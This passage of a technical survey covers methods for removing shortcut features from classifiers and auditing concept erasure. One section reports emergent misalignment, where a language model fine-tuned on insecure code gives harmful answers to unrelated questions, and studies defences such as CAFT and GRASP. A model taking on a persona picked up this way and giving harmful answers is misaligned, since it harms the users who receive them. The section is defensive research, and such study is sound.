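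A more basic problem is that a real feature can correlate with the label more strongly than the shortcut does. This cannot happen on ColoredMNIST, because the wrong labels limit the digit's agreement with y to 75%. But in the two-feature example, the lung correlates with the label more strongly than the tube does, so SITAR would penalize the lung more. With squared error and α = λ = 1, accuracy in the conflicting groups would fall from 90% to 56%. In the Dunedin X-rays, the presence of a tube correlates with pneumothorax at only 0.54, and any coordinate that correlated with pneumothorax more strongly would receive more noise than the tube.

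Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Let Samples Speak* that simplicity cannot define a shortcut, because a feature that is a shortcut in one task may be the target in another. If the task were to name the colour of the digits, colour would still be the easiest feature to learn, but removing it would remove the information the classifier needs.

### Comparing data sources

A record of where each example came from can partly replace labels for z. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several environments, such as hospitals. It is meant to learn a representation for which the same head is optimal in every environment. The idea is that a collapsed lung looks the same everywhere, while the link between drains and disease may differ between hospitals.

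Suppose the drain in the two-feature example agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases at one hospital and 70% at another. The best least-squares weight on x1 alone is 0.8 at both hospitals. The best weight on x2 alone is 0.64 at the first hospital and 0.32 at the second, so x1 passes the test and x2 fails.

Exact IRM is hard to compute. The usual version reduces the representation to a single score, fixes the head that multiplies it at 1, and penalizes each environment in which a slightly different multiplier would lower the error. A score that relies on the shortcut can avoid this penalty. For example, the best multiplier for x1 + 0.775x2 is 0.5 at every hospital, because a change in the agreement rate changes the score's covariance with y and its variance in the same proportion. Half that score therefore has a best multiplier of 1 everywhere and incurs no penalty.

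IRM selects the passing score with the lowest average error. When the agreement rates are 90% and 70%, it selects x1, which has a mean squared error of 0.20 compared with 0.27. But when the rates are 90% and 95%, it selects the mixed score, which has an error of 0.17. The mixed score is right in only 64% of conflicting cases, while ordinary least squares on the same data would be right in 87%.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, note that such methods only sometimes help on benchmarks, and ask when the data determine the invariant features. Their test is stricter than IRM's because it requires the whole distribution of y given the chosen features to be the same in every environment. The mixed score fails this test because it leaves more uncertainty about y at one hospital than at the other.

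In their main model, x has d dimensions. A subspace of k dimensions is related to y in the same way everywhere, and the other d − k dimensions follow the label differently in each environment e:

spurious features = μₑ y + noise.

In the example, μₑ is 0.8 at the first hospital and 0.4 at the second. Zhou and colleagues prove three results about this model.

- **Identical environments do not help.** If μₑ is the same everywhere, no amount of data identifies the invariant subspace.
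- **Sufficient variety identifies it.** If the differences between the μₑ cover all d − k spurious dimensions, the invariant subspace is unique, barring exact coincidences. Covering them takes at least d − k + 1 environments.
- **Similar environments need more data.** Under further regularity conditions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to k(d − k)/(mγ²), where m is the number of environments and γ is the largest difference between them in how any one spurious feature follows the label. Halving that difference quadruples the requirement.

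With 768 features and 10 invariant dimensions, the second condition would require 759 hospitals. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and removing a shortcut confined to a few dimensions can require far fewer.

Zhou and colleagues also show that even if the subspace is identifiable in principle, computing it may be impractical. They construct cases with one invariant direction and as few as two environments, in which an exhaustive search finds the direction from a moderate number of examples. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume is intractable. These are worst cases, so ordinary image datasets may not be this hard. In their simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

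On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with similar environments was 68% for standard training and 74% for IRM. With more varied environments, it was 84% and 86%. However, Zhou and colleagues added this variety by removing the bias that the environments shared, which also made the shortcut less useful, so the improvement cannot be attributed to variety alone.

They recommend measuring how much the environments differ before blaming an algorithm. For each learned feature, the engineer computes its correlation with y in every environment and subtracts the lowest value from the highest. If these differences are typically small, data from new kinds of sources will usually help more than further data from similar ones. This approach may work poorly for chest drains, because hospitals everywhere use them. The most useful additional source would be one where most patients have their X-ray before treatment.

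### Looking for the shortcut in a model's mistakes

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) starts from a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. If the classifier predicts "pneumothorax" for both a collapsed lung with a drain and a healthy lung with a drain, something the two images share may be the shortcut.

1. For each class, collect held-out examples that the classifier assigns to it correctly and others that it assigns to it wrongly.
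2. Find a subspace of K dimensions such that the existing head still assigns these examples to the same class when it sees only their projections onto the subspace. An additional term keeps the projections close to the original features.
3. Retrain the head to minimize the error on the full features divided by the error on the projections.

The ratio is low when the head does well with all the features and badly with the suspected shortcut alone. The representation does not change. A network may misclassify very few examples, so Zheng and colleagues instead use the half of each class with the higher loss. They keep only the examples on which the network is most confident.

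They compared the method with last-layer retraining on the same held-out data, without group labels for either. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Standard training | Last-layer retraining | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement on Waterbirds and CheXpert came from retraining the head on new data. Searching for a shortcut added at most about two points on those datasets, but 11 on CelebA. The retraining data have to be new to the network. When Zheng and colleagues used the Waterbirds training images instead, the method gave little improvement because the network already classified most of them correctly.

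Step 2 probably does not isolate the shortcut. In a two-class problem, projecting x onto the head's weight vector leaves every prediction unchanged, so that direction meets the requirement even though it mixes lung and tube features. Zheng and colleagues also found that using a randomly chosen subspace gave better results than using no penalty, so some of the benefit may come from discouraging reliance on any small set of directions.

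Li and colleagues look for outliers instead of mistakes. If the shortcut dominates the representation, an image of a collapsed lung without a drain will lie closer to the average for healthy lungs than to the average for collapsed ones. Their method splits each class by which average is nearer, then computes a new class average that weights the two groups equally. It then rescales and shifts each feature to bring the examples close to the new averages, and retrains the head.

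They prove that the division recovers the aligned and conflicting groups in a simple model if

(2ρ − 1)B² > 1,

where ρ is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label and B is the size of the shortcut feature relative to the real one. In the two-feature example, ρ is 0.9 and B is 1, so the left side is 0.8 and the condition fails. Most conflicting examples would stay on the wrong side of the division. The shortcut feature would have to be 12% larger than the real one for the method to work, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that weak shortcuts are a limitation.

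Real datasets may often meet the condition. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. On CheXpert, it rose from 31.2% to 70.2%.

### Learning the projection from the task loss alone

*Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses neither labels for z nor a separate rule for finding it. Its classifier, SeLop, classifies faces in images as real or manipulated and builds on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP represents each patch of an image with 1,024 numbers, but 32 directions account for over 75% of the variation in them. Wang and colleagues argue that these directions mostly record identity and background, which can become shortcuts, while traces of forgery are much fainter.

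SeLop inserts a projection into each of CLIP's last 12 layers. Each projection has a trainable matrix with 32 columns, which a standard procedure turns into perpendicular unit vectors Q. The layer then passes on

x − QQᵀx

for each patch. Training adjusts only the 12 matrices and the final classifier, a total of about 390,000 numbers, to reduce the ordinary classification loss.

After training on one collection of manipulated videos, SeLop averaged an AUROC of 0.902 on five others. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 0.896. On one of the five, Celeb-DF-v2, SeLop scored 0.901, while CLIP without the projections scored 0.763.

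Wang and colleagues explain that if Q captures a shortcut, removing it improves generalization, and that if Q captures real evidence, the loss will push Q away from that evidence. But the loss measures error on the training data, where the shortcut also helps, so removing any predictive direction raises the loss, whether the direction is legitimate or not.

In the two-feature example, deleting x2 raises the squared error from 0.165 to 0.20. Deleting the direction (−0.22, 0.66), which is perpendicular to the least-squares weights, leaves the error at 0.165. Training would therefore lead to the second deletion, and the remaining score would be that of the original classifier, which still uses the shortcut.

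As evidence that Q captures shortcuts, Wang and colleagues trained a new classifier on the removed subspace alone. Its AUROC was 0.54 on Celeb-DF-v2 and 0.66 on another collection. A shortcut would produce low scores like these because it should stop working on new data, but so would features that never predicted the label. Testing the removed subspace on the original collection would distinguish between these explanations, but the comparison covers only the five new collections.

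The method may work mainly by removing variation irrelevant to forgery, leaving fewer accidental patterns to fit in a limited training set. This would be useful, but it would not protect a classifier from a strong shortcut such as the drain. The amount removed also matters, because with 36 directions removed in each of 16 layers, AUROC on one collection was 0.713, below the 0.742 of CLIP without projections.

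### Unwanted personas in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a smaller dataset to teach it a particular task, but the dataset may also teach it a persona or a political slant. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they presented the same code as teaching examples, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

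Here the task takes the place of y and the persona takes the place of z. Every training example has the persona, so there are no conflicting examples to reweight.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies erasure during training.

1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer. One version uses principal components, the directions of greatest variation. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few recurring features.
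2. Label the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
3. During fine-tuning, subtract the component along those directions from the activations at chosen layers.

The model then cannot use those directions to reduce its training loss. An engineer has to label a few directions instead of thousands of examples, but still has to know which concept to look for.

### GRASP: blocking new reliance on the persona

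Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object both to requiring labels for the unwanted factor and to deleting it. The original model may use the factor legitimately. A coding model, for instance, might need some notion of malicious intent to understand a security flaw. The problem is the new association between the task and the factor, so they argue that training should leave the factor in place without adding new reliance on it.

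The GRASP method works on the model's weights instead of its activations. It uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small update ΔW to each chosen weight matrix W.

1. **Fine-tune normally.** The result includes the unwanted persona.
2. **Find the dominant direction.** For each matrix, compute the singular value decomposition of ΔW and keep the first pair of unit vectors, u and v. The largest component of the update responds to the pattern v in the layer's input and adds u to its output.
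3. **Start again from the original model.** At every training step, replace the gradient g of each matrix with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ.

The last step keeps uᵀWv at its original value. The model can still use this pair of directions as it did before, but fine-tuning cannot strengthen the connection between them. This constraint holds only approximately with the optimizer that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used. In one experiment, the average share of the update along the blocked pair fell from 0.718 to 0.015.

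GRASP has no labels, so it needs a reason to expect that the dominant direction is the persona. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, though with varying strength.
- The task is varied, so its average push spreads fairly evenly over r different directions.
- The persona's push is much stronger than the task's, because the original model did not expect this persona to accompany this task.

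Let s be the average strength of the persona's push and t that of the task's. If the true persona directions are u* and v*, then

|u·u*| |v·v*| ≥ 1 − 2t/(s√r) − a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√N,

where N is the number of examples. A value of 1 means perfect recovery. If the persona's push is four times as strong as the task's and the task spreads over 25 directions, the bound is 0.9 before sampling error. Blocking the pair then removes little of the task, at most a share of about 1/√r.

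### Three experiments with GRASP

In their first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues repeated the insecure-code study on a 32-billion-parameter model. They asked it eight general questions 100 times each and counted the misaligned answers, leaving out incoherent ones. The task score is the share of coding prompts that the model completed with insecure code, as it had been fine-tuned to do.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
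|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With incoherent answers included, the rate of misaligned answers was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and zero with GRASP. Zero misaligned answers in 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, so GRASP's advantage over the better CAFT version on this measure is small. GRASP's higher task score depends on the third pass, since after two passes its score was between those of the two CAFT versions.

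They also tried blocking a direction found using labelled answers. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass to 3.3% after two, which they attribute to the model learning other directions for the persona. There was no such rise with GRASP.

In the other two experiments, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one, they used 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice and scored how closely the model's medical answers followed the style of the training data. In the other, they used 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. They measured the substance of the model's financial advice and its political lean on topics such as immigration and gun control, from 0 for left to 1 for right. The two ablation rows are comparisons they ran themselves, in which they found directions without labels and deleted them from the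 activations.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Medical task (0–5) | Political lean | Financial substance (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during fine-tuning | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation only in use | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

In the medical experiment, GRASP reduced misalignment to about a fifth without lowering the task score. Ablation during fine-tuning left more misalignment than GRASP but gave a higher task score. Ablation only when the model was in use gave the fewest misaligned answers, but the model refused 65 of the 800 questions and followed the medical style much less closely.

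In the political results, GRASP had the smallest drift and gave the best financial advice of the fine-tuned models, which supports the argument for leaving the factor in place. But every fine-tuned model gave worse advice than the original, so fine-tuning on these posts had damaged the skill it was supposed to teach. GRASP recovered about a quarter of the loss.

### When GRASP's assumptions fail

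Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose tasks for which the assumptions were plausible, so the experiments do not show what happens when the assumptions are false. If the persona is not surprising, as with the teaching examples, the bound can fall below zero, in which case it guarantees nothing. They regard this as an advantage, because the bound then does not support a claim to have found a shortcut. However, the algorithm still blocks the dominant direction of each update, whatever that direction represents.

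GRASP can remove the target feature instead of the shortcut when the task is not varied, as in the two-feature classifier. The classifier's head is updated only along the direction (0.66, 0.22), which mostly represents the lung. If GRASP blocked that direction, the retrained head could use only the perpendicular one, (−0.22, 0.66). It would then rely on the drain and be wrong in 99% of conflicting cases.

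As a safeguard, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest checking for a clear gap between the first singular value and the second. In the medical experiment, the first was on average 2.3 times the second and accounted for 60% of the update's variance. In the political one, the figures were 2.8 times and 63%. If the gap comes after the first k values, the persona may occupy k directions, and GRASP can block them all. The gap should recur across weight matrices, random halves of the data and nearby checkpoints. If there is no clear gap, they advise against relying on the theorem.

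A gap shows that a few directions dominate the update, but those directions could represent either the persona or the task. In the insecure-code experiment, the model still learned the task with the direction blocked, which is good evidence that the direction did not represent the task. An engineer can run the same check on a new dataset, but still needs some idea of the unwanted behaviour to measure what the block removed.

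## Testing whether the attribute is really gone

The usual way to check an eraser is to train a probe to predict z from the edited features. But the probe may miss a shortcut that is still there, or it may predict z only because the features still encode the target label, which is correlated with z.

### Two tests that are too easy to pass

One common test is to train a linear probe on the eraser's fitting data and check that its AUROC is 0.5. LEACE guarantees this result, so it always passes this test. The AUROC was exactly 0.5 for all 85 pairs of CelebA attributes and all four image networks that He and colleagues tested. They then trained probes on photographs of people who weren't in the eraser's fitting data, and tested them on a third group of people. Linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image network, and small neural network probes averaged 0.86 to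 0.90.

Another test compares the probe with a guess based on the label alone. Let a be the share of X-rays with a chest tube that show a pneumothorax, and b the share of X-rays without a tube that do. Draw one X-ray with a tube and one without, and guess that the one with a pneumothorax has the tube. The guess is right with probability a(1 − b) and wrong with probability b(1 − a). Otherwise the diagnoses are the same, which counts as half right. The AUROC is therefore

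1/2 + (a − b)/2,

or 0.886 for the Dunedin X-rays. If x contains no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, no probe can beat this ceiling, so a higher score proves that x contains more.

A lower probe score does not prove that the attribute is gone. When He and colleagues compared only patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE, a probe could still tell who had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771, even though the best probe's score of 0.804 had looked safe.

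### Scoring within each label

The within-label score is a weighted average of two AUROCs for z, one among examples with a positive label and one among examples with a negative label:

within-label AUROC = v₁ · AUROC₁ + v₀ · AUROC₀.

Each weight is proportional to the number of available pairs, which is the number of examples with the attribute times the number without it. The probe also receives y, so it can use all the information x adds to the label. If x is independent of z within each label, the expected score is 0.5.

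The two-feature example shows how much the overall and within-label AUROCs can differ. After global erasure, the surviving score is x1 − 0.8x2. Its overall AUROC for detecting a drain is 0.55, far below the label-only ceiling of 0.90. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the score is on average 1.6 units lower for those with a drain than for those without. Reversing the score therefore identifies the drain with a within-label AUROC of 0.96.

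On the Dunedin X-rays, only about 20% of the pairs in the overall AUROC have the same diagnosis, so the score mostly reflects how the probe ranks patients with different diagnoses. LEACE disrupts that ranking.

| Probe for the tube | Original features | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe, all X-rays | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Best probe, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear probe, within diagnoses | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

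The first row suggests that TC-LEACE leaks more than LEACE, but the second shows almost no difference. TC-LEACE scores higher overall because it is designed to keep the association between the tube and the diagnosis.

An eraser can even add information about z. He et al. tested a published method for chest X-rays that subtracts the part of each image's features that its recorded attribute predicts. A neural network's within-label AUROC for the attribute rose from 0.877 to 0.944. In the earlier two-feature example, this kind of subtraction turns x1 into x1 − 0.8z, which raises the within-label AUROC for the drain from 0.5 to 0.99.

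An average over labels can hide leakage within one of them. After TC-LEACE, linear probes predicted the attribute with an AUROC of 0.594 among patients with a pneumothorax and 0.651 among those without one. Part of this leakage came from estimation error. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE to the test images, while still training the probe on others, these AUROCs fell to 0.483 and 0.502. LEACE still left 0.530 and 0.564 in the same setup, so more data would not have removed its leakage.

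### When the probe reads the label

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) describe the opposite error in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They prove that a probe for the shortcut attribute z may use features of the target label y even when the features of z are enough for perfect accuracy.

Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which keep the nearest examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on data that a linear boundary can separate. Suppose the lung feature is always ±1, while the tube feature is ±1 in aligned images, where the tube is faint, and ±3 in conflicting ones, where it is clear. A probe that uses only the tube feature is always right, and its nearest examples lie 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that weights both features equally is also always right,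 but its nearest examples lie 1.41 units away, so training leads to the second probe.

INLP would then delete the direction of those equal weights, leaving the lung feature minus the tube feature. This difference is zero in every aligned image, whether or not the lung is collapsed, so the representation no longer separates the aligned groups by diagnosis. The conflicting images still differ by tube status. If the probe used only the lung feature, INLP would delete the label and leave the shortcut in place.

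Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for adversarial training. Under their assumptions, an encoder that keeps some of z can defeat the adversary just as well as one that removes z. It also gives the main classifier a larger margin, so training favours the encoder that keeps some of z.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use z because their training examples all had the same value of z. A good eraser should leave such a classifier unchanged. They used three real text datasets and an artificial one, and varied how often y and z agreed in the eraser's data.

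- **INLP destroyed the label.** On MultiNLI, with contradiction again as y and negation words such as "never" as z, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60% when y and z were correlated. Retraining the head after each round did not prevent a similar drop.
- **Stopping early could make things worse.** In the artificial text, y was whether a sentence contained number words and z was its length. When the labels agreed 80% of the time and INLP stopped at the first drop in accuracy, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. It had moved it less before erasure.
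- **Adversarial training left the shortcut in place.** It reduced reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the tweets. It also made some clean classifiers start using z.

They also trained probes on the features of clean classifiers. Accuracy was about the expected 50% when y and z were unrelated, but rose as the correlation between them increased. A probe that beats chance therefore doesn't prove that removal failed. Similarly, x1 alone predicts the drain 88% of the time without recording it.

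### What later erasers fixed

Some of these failures were specific to INLP. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared INLP with newer erasers on BERT. Amnesic probing removes a property from a model's features and measures how much the model's performance drops. They removed each word's grammatical role and measured accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before removal. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

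| Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy without grammatical role | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | About 40 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | About 40 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

INLP did less damage than random deletion, so its result doesn't show whether BERT used grammatical roles. Mean projection and LEACE did much more damage than their controls. In a second control, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the true grammatical labels back to a slightly modified model. Accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP, which had evidently destroyed other information too.

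These controls do not solve the problem of a label that is correlated with the attribute. LEACE trains no probe, but it still deletes part of y. In the two-feature example, a clean classifier uses only x1, but after LEACE it also depends on the drain, and its accuracy in the aligned groups falls from 97.7% to 62%. TC-LEACE passes this test because it leaves x1 unchanged. LEACE also failed a similar test that Holstege and colleagues ran on BERT.

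### Present is not the same as used

A reliable probe can show that x contains z, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that language models encode linguistic properties they do not need for their task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that the original amnesic probing study found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's task depended on it.

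How well a probe can read an attribute doesn't reliably show whether the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) replaced parts of the internal features of image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' features, but replacing those features did not affect the network's answer. In middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

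In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch in 230,697 chest X-rays. They removed one attribute at a time from the features of six networks, retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings, and measured the average drop in AUROC.

| Attribute | AUROC of a linear probe | Drop after removal |
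|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The first two rows are good evidence that linear classifiers made little use of sex or race. The third is harder to interpret because heart failure causes some of the findings, such as fluid in the lungs, so removing it probably removes real evidence as well. Across all 24 attributes, the strength of the association between attribute and finding explained about half of the variation in the drop. One would also expect this if removal were deleting part of the label.

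The result applies only to linear use of the features. After removal, a neural network could still identify sex and race with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. The removal itself may have added some of this signal, because Kim and colleagues subtracted the part of the features predicted by each patient's recorded attribute, and the same kind of step increased leakage on the Dunedin X-rays.

They also found that a performance gap between groups is poor evidence that a classifier uses the attribute. The average gap in AUROC between racial groups was 0.071 before they removed race and 0.070 afterward.

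### Testing what the classifier uses

The most direct test is to change z in the input, hold everything else fixed and check whether the prediction changes. With text, this can be as simple as padding a sentence. For images, *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The method adds some noise to an X-ray, then removes it while a separate drain detector steers the image towards having or not having a drain. An automatically generated mask limits the changes to a small region.

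They trained pneumothorax classifiers on data with different correlations and measured how much the predicted probability changed when they added or removed a drain.

| Collapsed lungs with a drain in training | AUROC, same correlation | AUROC, balanced test set | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The change in predicted probability grows with the correlation, as it should if the test measures reliance on the drain. For the most biased classifier, adding a drain raised the probability by 0.22 on average, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04, so testing removal alone would have missed most of the effect.

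The image generators that make these edits can learn the same correlation as the classifier, so an edit meant to remove the drain might also make the lung look healthier. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by training the drain detector only on images of diseased patients. In their test with pacemakers, predictions moved by an average of 0.12 in either direction, even for a classifier trained on balanced data. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the changes were probably mostly random. The signed average is therefore worth reporting too, and comparing with the result for a classifier trained on balanced data.

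If nobody can edit the input, a decorrelated test set is the next best option. Kina and Petersen built one with equal numbers of X-rays in all four combinations of drain and diagnosis. One of their X-ray collections had no drain labels, so they trained a drain detector and kept only the images it classified with the highest confidence. This probably excludes faint drains, which may make the shortcut look stronger than it is in practice.

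Kumar and colleagues propose a summary for such data, the spuriousness score:

|1 − accuracy in conflicting groups / accuracy of a clean classifier in those groups|.

On artificial text, the score closely tracked the effect of editing the input, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.95. But it can miss a shortcut that erasure has reversed. In the two-feature example, LEACE only moves the errors to the aligned groups, which the score doesn't include, so the score falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and looks like an improvement.

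The classifier's own output can also be checked. On the original Dunedin features, the linear classifier's score for pneumothorax ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.909, above the ceiling of 0.886, so the score contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. This does not prove that the classifier used the tube itself, because doctors tend to drain larger collapses and the score may reflect their size. As with any probe, an AUROC below the ceiling does not rule out that the classifier uses the tube.

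### An audit checklist

1. **Separate the data by patient.** Use one set to fit the eraser, another to train and choose the probes, and a third to test them. Images of the same patient should never be in more than one set.
2. **Use several kinds of probe.** Include at least a linear model, a neural network and a support vector machine, each with y as an extra input. Features that hide z from one kind can still reveal it to another, as *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* found.
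3. **Report a score for each label.** Give the within-label average and the label-only ceiling alongside them. If global invariance is the goal, the overall score matters too, and it should be close to 0.5.
4. **Measure the noise.** Shuffle z among the probe's training examples with the same label, retrain, and repeat. On the Dunedin X-rays, He and colleagues set the threshold for detecting leakage at 0.578 this way, compared with 0.523 on CelebA.
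5. **Give confidence intervals.** Resample patients rather than images. The interval for the within-label score of 0.771 was 0.744 to 0.797. It does not include the variation from retraining the probe, and more than half of the score's weight depends on the 170 X-rays with a tube and no pneumothorax.
6. **Run the eraser on a clean classifier.** Its accuracy should not fall, and it should not start responding to z.
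7. **Test use as well as presence.** Edit the input if possible. Otherwise, report accuracy in all four groups of a decorrelated test set.

Choosing a probe also requires enough validation data. He and colleagues had only one to nine X-rays with a tube and no pneumothorax in each validation set, so they had to choose probes by their overall score. With one of the other image networks, this gave a within-label score of 0.648, while using the neural-network probe alone gave 0.731. When validation data are this scarce, reporting every probe's score is safer.

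| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe is at 0.5 on the fitting data but higher on new data | Estimation error | Fit the eraser to more examples, especially of rare combinations |
| Linear probes are near 0.5 on new data but neural networks are not | Linear erasure left nonlinear information | Use nonlinear erasure if a nonlinear model will receive the features |
| The overall score is below the label-only ceiling, but the within-label score is well above 0.5 | Global erasure left z readable within labels | Erase within labels |
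| The overall score is above 0.5, but every probe is near 0.5 within each label | The probes infer z from y | Nothing, unless the goal is global invariance |
| Only one label shows leakage | Too few examples of one combination | Collect more of them |
| The within-label score rises after erasure | The eraser subtracted an amount based on the recorded z | Use an eraser that does not need z for each example |
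| Deleting random directions does as much damage | The eraser deletes too many dimensions | Replace INLP with LEACE or TC-LEACE |
| A clean classifier gets worse or starts using z | The eraser deleted features of y | Reweight the data or erase within labels |
| Accuracy is much lower in aligned groups than in conflicting ones | The classifier uses the shortcut in reverse | Erase within labels |
| Probes find z, but editing it does not change predictions | The head does not use z | Keep the head fixed, and test again after any retraining |
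| Editing z changes the predictions of a classifier trained on balanced data | The edit changes more than z | Inspect the edited images and compare signed averages |

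## Whether removal makes classifiers more robust than other defences

A classifier can pass every test of erasure and still miss more untreated patients than one whose features record the drain. Removal is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy where the shortcut fails, and does so by more than simpler defences. Most of the comparisons below therefore use worst-group accuracy. This measure also covers groups where the shortcut agrees with the label, so merely reversing the shortcut does not improve it.

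### The benchmarks

Three datasets appear in most comparisons. The table shows the number of training examples in each group under the splits of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues.

| Dataset and cue | Label | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, water background | Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| | Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |
| CelebA, male | Blond | 1,387 | 22,880 |
| | Not blond | 66,874 | 71,629 |
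| MultiNLI, negation word | Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| | Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| | Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 |

In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. In CelebA, only 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women. Only 15% of people overall are blond, so a classifier could miss blond men because of their gender or because the label is rare. In MultiNLI, the classifier predicts whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Few of the second sentences contain a negation word, but 76% of those that do are contradictions.

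Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the Waterbirds validation set is more evenly balanced than the training set. This affects many published results, because a method that trains on validation images gets better data than one that trains only on the training set.

### The rival defences

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst. At each step it computes the average loss L in every group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(ηL), and rescales the weights to add up to one. The constant η controls how fast the weights change. The network then takes a training step on the weighted sum of the losses. Groups with high losses gain weight until the network improves on them. The method needs a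 label for z on every training example.

Other methods infer the groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, then trains a second that gives more weight to the training examples the first got wrong. The first network's mistakes are useful only early in training, because a large network eventually fits every example. Practitioners therefore have to choose when to stop training it, usually using validation images labelled for z.

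Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for a signal that remains after training and identifies conflicting examples, those where the shortcut points to the wrong label. A network classifies aligned examples by a shared rule but has to memorize conflicting ones individually, which should make its predictions on them more fragile. Kumar blurs each Waterbirds training image and flags it if the prediction changes. This flagged about 70% of the conflicting images, 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Of the 462 flagged images, 293 were false alarms, because aligned images are much more common. Retraining with equal weight on the flagged and unflagged images of each class raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

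The third alternative defence is deep feature reweighting, by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson. It refits the classifier's head on equal numbers of held-out examples from each group, so only those examples need group labels.

### Why the features may need no editing

In the two-feature example, balancing the four groups makes x2 independent of y, so a least-squares head fitted to the balanced data gives x2 no weight and uses only x1. Group DRO with squared error produces the same classifier, because any weight on x2 would help one pair of groups at the expense of the other. TC-LEACE also leaves only x1. If an engineer will fit a linear head only once, editing the features has no advantage over balancing the data in this example.

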